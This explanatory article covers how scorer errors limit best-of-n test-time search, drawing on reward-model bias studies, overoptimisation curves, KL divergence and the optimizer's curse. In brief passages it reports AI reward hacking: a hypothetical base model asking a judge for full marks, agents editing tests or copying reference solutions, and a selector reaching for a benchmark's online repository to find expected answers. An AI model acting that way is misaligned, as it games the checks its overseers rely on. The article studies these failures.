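# Goodhart's law in test-time search: how a scorer's errors limit what searching over candidate outputs can gain

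## What is test-time search, and why can its scorer mislead it?

Test-time search is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, and some procedure picks among them. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a mathematics problem, a second program scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the scores track correctness well, the user gets a much better answer than a typical one. But the second program makes mistakes, so an answer can get the highest score either because it is good or because the program overrates it.

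Each of the 100 answers is a *candidate*, one complete output sampled for a given prompt. The *base model* is the fixed model that writes the candidates, and the *scorer*, or proxy, is whatever ranks them. *True quality* is what the user wants the search to maximise. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so their experiments use a trusted measure instead, often called the gold reward. The *scorer error* is a candidate's score minus its true quality. *Best-of-n*, the procedure in the example, samples n candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score. The number n is the *budget*.

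*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides search methods into parallel ones, which generate whole outputs side by side, sequential ones, which build each step on the last, and hybrids of the two. CodeMonkeys, a software-repair system described by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a hybrid. It drafts 10 candidate edits for each reported bug and revises each draft over up to eight rounds. It then uses tests written by the model to narrow the candidates to three, and a final selection stage chooses one.

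Best-of-n is the simplest of these methods and the easiest to analyse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It can also work surprisingly well. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

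### Where scorers go wrong

Many scorers are reward models, which learn from comparisons. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, each training example is usually a prompt with two completions, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and the model learns to output a number that predicts which was chosen. Good comparisons are scarce, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) adds that goals such as safety are hard to turn into a number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more data beyond that point helped.

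The labels are noisy too. Annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built on long research reports, agreed on 63% of items at first and about 85% after discussion. A reward model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how hard the comparisons are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top models scored above 95% on the original RewardBench, while the best reward model reached only 64.3% on the harder JudgeBench.

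Some of the errors follow a pattern. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as they could. They compared the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges with the choice of a human majority. The models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

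The figure for lists is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because people mostly liked the lists too. The clearer failures are on vagueness and jargon, where reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The judges also picked the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people picked it in about 50%. The training data is part of the cause. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A model can learn a real but modest human preference like this one and apply it far too widely.

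Correcting a scorer's bias can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct one (171 words on average) or a padded correct one (477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised length and so sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Across several question sets, reward-model accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. Earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that appending a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical answer raises its score.

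Test suites fail differently, because they check only the inputs their writers thought of. A test suite is a *verifier*, a scorer that judges whether an answer is correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django that required code to convert a database password to a string before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. With strengthened tests, Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks.

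Professionally built suites do better. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had a coding agent write new tests for problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. They confirmed that 589 of 20,375 programs accepted by the official tests, or 2.9%, were buggy. Pooling five agents raised the count to 906, which is still a lower bound. These percentages are shares of *accepted* programs. To calculate the *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, one would also need to know how many wrong programs the tests rejected. Verifiers can also reject correct answers. In an example from V and colleagues, a rule that expects "2 hours" marks "120 minutes" wrong.

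An error rate of a few per cent may be tolerable when a scorer grades one answer. The same error rate is a bigger problem in best-of-n, which selects the candidate with the highest score, because badly overrating a candidate makes it more likely to be selected.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

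That wording covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its basic model, a decision-maker cannot see the goal and so keeps only the states of the world where a proxy exceeds some threshold. Best-of-n does much the same, with a threshold that rises as n grows.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score equals quality plus a random error, selecting for a high score favors both high quality and a large positive error. Among 100 essays of similar merit, the winner is largely the one with the largest positive error. This happens with every imperfect proxy, but it is the mildest of the four types. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* argues that when noise is the only problem, the top-scoring option is still the best choice, even though its score is too high. Gao and colleagues prove a version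 of this for normally distributed quality and noise, and note that the result can fail for other noise distributions.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, so a search over thousands of candidates returns a rambling answer longer than any in the model's training data. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example in which points have positively correlated proxy and goal values, but none lies outside a circle centred on the average. Sampling more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value improves both values at first. With enough samples, the selected point sits at the circle's outermost point in the proxy direction, where the goal value is only average. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to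 be the main reason that true quality eventually fell in their experiments, but they did not isolate the cause.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on the proxy instead of on what drives the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. A user who notices this and tells the base model to pad every candidate before the scorer picks one will get longer answers that are no more informative. Definitions differ on whether plain best-of-n can suffer from this. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says the effect disappears when one only samples and chooses, since choosing a long answer does not change what made it long. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any reward model that relies on a feature correlated with quality only through a common cause, and expect the result to look much like regressional Goodhart. The stricter usage seems more helpful here because it separates choosing among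 candidates from changing how the base model writes them.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a base model that has learned what influences a judge might include in a candidate a request that the judge give it full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

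### How hard does best-of-n select?

*KL divergence* is the standard measure for comparing the selection pressure of different search budgets. It measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the base model's. For each output, we divide the probability that the search returns it by the probability that the base model writes it in a single attempt, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the search returns, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

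OpenAI gives a simple case. If one keeps sampling until an output falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base model. Insisting on the top 1% of outputs therefore costs log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 is gentler than that, since about 37% of the time none of the 100 candidates is in the top 1%. Its KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

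The derivation replaces each score with its quantile u, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. Because u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample, the density for the highest of n independent samples, n·u^(n−1), is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

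| Budget n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Compute grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute and adds about 4 nats. OpenAI regards this as the main limitation of best-of-n. In tasks such as summarisation, its researchers could typically train with reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that point. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise.

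Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when tied scores and repeated outputs are negligible. If no output has probability above δ, this requires n²δ to be far below 1, so at n = 100 every output must be much rarer than one in 10,000. Long answers meet this condition easily, unlike one-word answers. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

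Ties matter because many verifiers output only pass or fail. If 10% of candidates pass and the search returns a random passing candidate, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats, however large the search budget.

### Overstatement, plateau and decline

People use "Goodhart's law" for three outcomes of a larger search that have quite different consequences. In an invented example, the average candidate has a true quality of 5 out of 10. A search over 100 candidates returns an answer that scores 9 but has a true quality of 7. The score overstates quality, but the search has still gained two points over the average candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the returned answer scores 9.5 and its true quality is still 7, so the extra 900 candidates didn't improve it. With 10,000, the score rises to 9.8 while true quality falls to 6.

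Only the last step is *overoptimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking: true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The *peak budget*, the n at which true quality is highest, is below 10,000 in this example. Even past the peak, the answer with a true quality of 6 is better than a single random sample.

When a search selects the candidate with the highest noisy score, that score will almost inevitably overstate the candidate's quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. It is a problem for anyone who reports the winning score as a result, but it isn't in itself a reason to search less. Gains from search can also plateau without scorer error, because even with a perfect verifier, more search adds little once nearly every batch of candidates contains a correct answer.

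El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formally distinguish plateau from decline. Under their "weak" Goodhart's law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and under the "strong" law it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the rarest, largest discrepancies between the measure and the goal.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the best-of-n accuracy of real models on school mathematics problems rising and then falling as the budget grows. This rise and fall is one of four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe for true quality as selection gets stronger. The others are steady improvement, immediate decline, and an early dip followed by recovery. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same four for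 problems with right and wrong answers. In their analysis, going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. The outcome at very large budgets depends on whether the highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers. A scorer can therefore do well on pairwise comparisons and improve results at small n, but still pick wrong answers almost every time once n is large enough.

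## Does more search make outputs worse in practice?

More search can make outputs worse, but most published measurements do not show a decline at the budgets researchers have tried. The clearest declines occur with weak scorers, and one of the best-known appears only after several hundred candidates.

### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that several later studies reuse. They trained a 6-billion-parameter base model on the problems and sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the verifier was the scorer in best-of-n.

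Search helped a lot at first. With 100 candidates, the 6-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered only once. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 candidates, or about 5 nats of KL divergence, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches turn up more solutions that fool the verifier. This fits their finding that letting several top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer was more accurate than taking the top one. Accuracy was highest when the top three to five solutions voted out of 100 candidates, and when about the top 30 voted out of 3,200.

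This experiment measures true quality by checking whether a solution's final answer matches the known one, not by using a learned model. The check is imperfect because some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and those solutions count as correct in both the training labels and the test results.

### Measuring the whole curve

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how the rise and fall in quality depend on the scorer, but this required far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the higher-scoring output in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then used best-of-n to select outputs from a 1.2-billion-parameter base model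 by proxy score, and measured the quality of the selected outputs with the gold model.

Running a separate search for every budget would have been wasteful, so they estimated the results for all the smaller budgets from one large pool of candidates. Suppose the pool has four candidates, ranked by proxy score, and the budget is two. Of the six possible pairs, the top candidate has the higher proxy score in three, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 gives the expected gold score of best-of-2. The same method works for any budget up to the size of the pool. The estimate is unbiased and less noisy than one made by repeatedly drawing random subsets.

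The gold scores followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the base model's average is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Quality therefore peaks at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the location of the peak and not its height.)

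If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 candidates. The table gives the gain at four budgets, in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Budget n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat, so searching too much mostly wastes compute. A search over 60,000 candidates uses 600 times as much compute as one over 100 and gives a slightly worse result, but both achieve more than 90% of the best possible gain. The gain returns to zero only at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In this example, that is 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion candidates.

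The peak budget is also very sensitive to β, because n grows exponentially with the KL divergence. With α still at 1, the peak is at about 150 candidates when β = 0.25 and about 180,000 when β = 0.15. A modest improvement in a scorer can therefore move the start of the decline from a budget that people commonly use to one that almost nobody would use.

A formula with two free coefficients can fit almost any single hump, so a successful prediction is more convincing evidence than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the search to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new gold scores well.

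Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies gave better gold scores overall and had a lower β, which they interpret as larger reward models being more robust. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of training data. The size of the base model mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its outputs were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They compared only these two sizes, so this result is tentative.

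They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A straight line in d looked about right but fitted badly, and the formulas they tried underestimated the score at larger budgets. This is inconvenient for users, who can see the proxy score but usually not the gold one.

The curve is also an average over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can follow a different path. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the sampled answer at n = 1 was a confused passage about mussels. At n = 10 it was "A sponge", at n = 100 a description of a tornado, and at n = 30,000 a definition of a pothole. The proxy score rose throughout, from −0.19 to 0.95. The gold score rose from −0.52 to 0.48, fell to −0.34, then rose to 0.55.

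### Is the decline real if a model defines quality?

One objection to this experiment is that the gold model is itself a proxy. It learned from human comparisons and has its own errors, so Gao and colleagues measured one reward model's scores diverging from another's. For example, the gold model scored the pothole definition higher than "a sponge", the standard answer to the riddle.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and that reward models tend to resemble one another. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. If the proxy and the gold model both score confident nonsense highly, for example, the experiment understates the decline. But the gold model may also be unreliable on the unusual outputs that a very large search finds, and the experiment overstates the decline if good outputs among them get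 gold scores that are too low.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a partial check, because people judged the summaries selected from as many as 2,048 candidates. One scorer was ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the others were learned reward models. Selecting by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries than selecting by a reward model, and quality appeared to decline after searching far fewer candidates. So the decline doesn't depend on using a synthetic judge, and it seems to start earlier with a cruder scorer.

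More search looks less harmful in preference tests with smaller budgets. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) compared a training method with best-of-n, whose performance on dialogue and summarisation levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 candidates. The largest budget was 128, so the experiment could not have shown a later fall.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the objection more completely. Cobbe and colleagues had already found a decline on such a task, though with only one kind of scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested four public reward models on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection, and on 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to simulate best-of-n. They judged true quality by whether the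 final answer was correct.

With OASST, the smallest of the four scorers at 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n increased, while the score kept rising. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy at n = 8,192 as a percentage of the base model's accuracy without search.

| Base model | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
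| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

The other tasks showed a similar split. Huang and colleagues report 11 combinations of task and base model for each scorer. With OASST, a search over 8,192 candidates did worse than no search in nine of the 11, and in five of those nine the loss was more than twice the stated error. With the other three scorers, a search of that size did not do worse than no search in any of the 33 combinations.

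A positive entry in the table does not rule out overoptimisation, since a search can be well past its peak and still beat a single sample. But some of the accuracy curves did rise all the way, and Huang and colleagues show why for one GSM8K problem. Among the responses to that problem, ARMO-RM scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so a large enough search of them would always return a right answer.

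The OASST results are also worse than the curve from Gao and colleagues might suggest. On that curve, search does worse than no search only when the KL divergence exceeds four times its value at the peak. A budget of 8,192 candidates corresponds to 8 nats, so for search to do worse than no search at that budget, the peak would have to be at 2 nats (about 20 candidates) or less. This calculation is rough because accuracy need not follow the same formula as a gold reward. The checkable tasks confirm that true quality can fall, but not that it follows the formula. It is also unclear how much of OASST's weakness comes from its size, because the four scorers differ in training data too.

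### How common is decline?

Gui, Shao and colleagues conducted the broadest survey so far in *Whether or Where?* (October 2026). They used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four base models, covering mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Each response was labelled as correct or incorrect. They scored the responses with thirteen learned reward models, giving 65 pairs of task and scorer.

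For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt with that of all 32. If the top four are correct less often than the average response, the scorer is misleading among the high-scoring responses, which are the ones best-of-n selects. The top four were less accurate in six of the 65 pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The table lists these six by rank accuracy, which measures how reliably the scorer places correct responses above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

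| Scorer on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best n (up to 32) | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B met the strict definition of a rise followed by a fall, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the loss. Searching with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B made outputs worse from the second candidate onward. For the remaining two, the benefit of stopping early was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

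These failures come mostly from poor overall ranking. None of the six scorers was much better than chance at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and four were worse than chance. The best budgets also fit the condition Yano and colleagues derived for when a second candidate helps. The two scorers with rank accuracy above 0.5 peak at n = 2, and the four below 0.5 peak at n = 1. A developer who had measured rank accuracy on programming problems would have had good reason to avoid all six. None of them is the more worrying kind of scorer, which ranks well overall but fails among the candidates it scores highest.

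Six pairs out of 65 can fairly be called "rare", but all six were on the programming task, where 13 scorers were tested. One of the six was Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so a large scorer can fail this way too. The wrong programs that scored highest were typically polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python and to include documentation. These reward models score a program from its text, so the result is weak evidence about searches that run tests.

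The danger also depended on which base model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four choices were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five scorers also helped with some base models and hurt with others. A search budget that is safe for one base model and scorer may therefore be unsafe for another pair, even on the same task.

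In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues searched over up to 256 candidates. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 500 MATH problems and the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and four newer reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received the question and the answer in the normal format, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically supported decline. Seven of the eight peaked before 256 candidates, but accuracy then fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, well within the error. On GSM8K, all four curves peaked between 12 and 24 candidates, so most of the search there brought no gain but also no clear loss.

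Accuracy did clearly decline in one case, when they gave the Tulu-3 reward model only the answer to each MATH problem, formatted as a user's message. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no supported decline, so the missing question cannot be the whole explanation, and the unusual format may be partly responsible. This suggests that a formatting mistake could make an otherwise usable scorer unsafe to search against.

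The survey is weaker evidence about the newest systems than its date suggests, because the public collection dates from 2024 and its base models include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Newer base models might produce fewer wrong answers for a scorer to overrate, or their wrong answers might be more persuasive.

### What 32 or 256 candidates cannot show

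A pool of 32 responses contains no information about how best-of-1,000 would perform. This matters in practice because the scorer's most damaging errors may be too rare to appear in a small pool.

Suppose a scorer works well except that the 0.1% of candidates it scores highest are all wrong. Best-of-n returns one of these whenever any of the n samples is in that group, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. At n = 32 that probability is 3%, so the defect would be hard to distinguish from noise, but it rises to 23% at n = 256 and more than 99.9% at n = 8,192.

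Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any accuracy curve measured up to some budget, there is another possible scorer whose curve matches it as closely as one likes over the measured range, but whose accuracy eventually returns to that of a random pick. So measurements on a finite pool cannot guarantee that more search will remain safe. The theorem shows that such a scorer is possible, but gives no reason to think that real scorers behave this way.

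A test can miss a decline that begins beyond the largest number of candidates it tries. Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline only after 400 candidates, so they would have reported steady improvement if they had stopped at 256. But for someone who plans to use 32 candidates, a test with 32 responses per prompt covers the relevant range, provided that the prompts and the base model match the intended use.

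### Agents and robots

Two studies from November 2026 look at systems that search repeatedly within one task. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) concerns language-model agents in which a selector model chooses among candidate actions at each turn. A judge examined all 2,300 attempts that passed their task's tests and labelled 17 as reward hacking, with no significant increase under best-of-n. Reward hacking here is narrower than overoptimisation and means cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. The result suggests that the measured gains were genuine. However, the selector sometimes favoured shortcuts. In one task it chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online code repository, on the reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer.

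Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model repeatedly proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the simulated robot carried out the one that scored best for progress and safety. Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator. In one version, the predicted object positions were off by about 10 centimetres, and in two others the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly.

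Across 60 task settings and all three kinds of error, search still helped. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, 75 candidates gave 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. Search with the flawed scorers therefore achieved about half of the error-free gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

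More search made results worse on some tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human hands fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When the arm responded too weakly, violations on a banana-placing task rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and the banana figures rest on ten attempts at each number of candidates, so they don't show how often more search does harm.

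Their decision-by-decision analysis is better evidence. They took saved sets of 75 candidates, discarded every action that the flawed simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the remaining action with the best progress score. This rule selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when they applied it to the first five candidates in each set, and in 161 decisions when they applied it to all 75. The situations and the scorer were the same both times, so the additional unsafe choices came from the larger search.

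## How does selecting on a score change true quality?

A larger search finds more candidates that the scorer overrates, but also more that are really good. Whether the selected candidate's true quality rises or falls depends on how quality varies with the score, especially among the highest scores. If the scorer's only error is independent Gaussian noise, a larger search never lowers true quality on average.

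### Quality plus independent noise

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score then has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.77.

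| Budget n | Winning score | True quality of the winner | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates quality by more, but quality still rises in every row. The noise mainly makes the search inefficient. With a perfect scorer, the search would need only 16 candidates to reach a quality of 1.77, instead of the 100 it needs with this scorer.

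Even with a perfect scorer, gains slow as the number of candidates, n, grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log n). In the table, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds about 0.7 to true quality, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.4.

When quality and error have different variances, the winner keeps a different share of its score. Write R for quality, S for the score, and

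λ = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The covariance of R − λS with the score is Var(quality) − λ(Var(quality) + Var(error)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so R − λS has the same average at every score. If quality and error both average zero, that average is also zero, so candidates with score s have an average quality of λs. The number λ, called the *shrinkage factor*, is 1/2 in the table and would be 1/5 if the error had four times the variance of quality.

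Best-of-n selects using only the scores, so a winner with a score of 4 has the same expected quality as any other candidate with a score of 4. The winner's expected quality is therefore λ times its expected score. The expected winning score rises with n, so in this model the winner's expected quality rises too, although the expected score always overstates it.

Gao and colleagues proved this result for normal quality and noise. Gold scores fell in their experiments, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Their fitted curve, R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, is consistent with this. In the table, true quality divided by d stays between 0.92 and 0.95 from n = 10 to n = 10,000, so independent normal noise gives nearly a straight line. It lowers α but can't account for the downward bend that β measures.

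### The optimizer's curse

The winner's curse can also occur outside auctions, when one person estimates the value of several options and takes the highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in a 2006 paper on decision analysis and called it the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 10 options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. This is best-of-n with a shrinkage factor of zero, because the options have the same true value and the search can only select noise.

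*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average for every option, the error of the option with the highest estimate averages zero or more. The proof works for errors of any distribution. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error is at least as large as B's. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero, and A's must average at least that.

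A reward model that overrates all long answers is biased, and the scores of the answers it selects can be further from their true quality than noise alone would make them.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options clearly differ in true value, though less than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in that paper's simulation. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

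Shared errors also weaken the curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. In best-of-n, a scorer can therefore overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount without changing which answer wins.

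*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four versions of an instruction. Hu and Tang picked the version that scored best on a small set of test questions, then checked how far it led the round's average on other questions. With 16 test questions, its lead on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the test questions, depending on the model and task.

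These percentages are direct estimates of the shrinkage factor. For test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's prediction of the factor was off by 0.064 on average, and it was too optimistic when the versions' true effects included extreme values. Hu and Tang point out that animal and plant breeders use the same equation, in which the offspring of selected parents exceed the population average by only the heritable fraction of their parents' lead.

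### Correcting the score without changing the winner

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage. The decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how the options' true values vary, then ranks the options by posterior mean. In the normal example, this means multiplying each score by λ, which turns the winning score of 3.55 into 1.77, the winner's average true value. The correction remains valid after selection because the posterior mean already accounts for the scores, which are the only information the search uses to choose.

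The remedy depends on a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from. Hu and Tang could estimate the shrinkage factor from their own data because each score was an average over many test questions, and they could measure its noise from the variation between questions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 percentage points too high on average, and shrinking them reduced the discrepancy to 0.6 points. A reward model is harder to correct this way because it typically gives an answer the same score every time. Repeated scoring therefore doesn't expose its errors, and estimating λ requires trusted quality labels.

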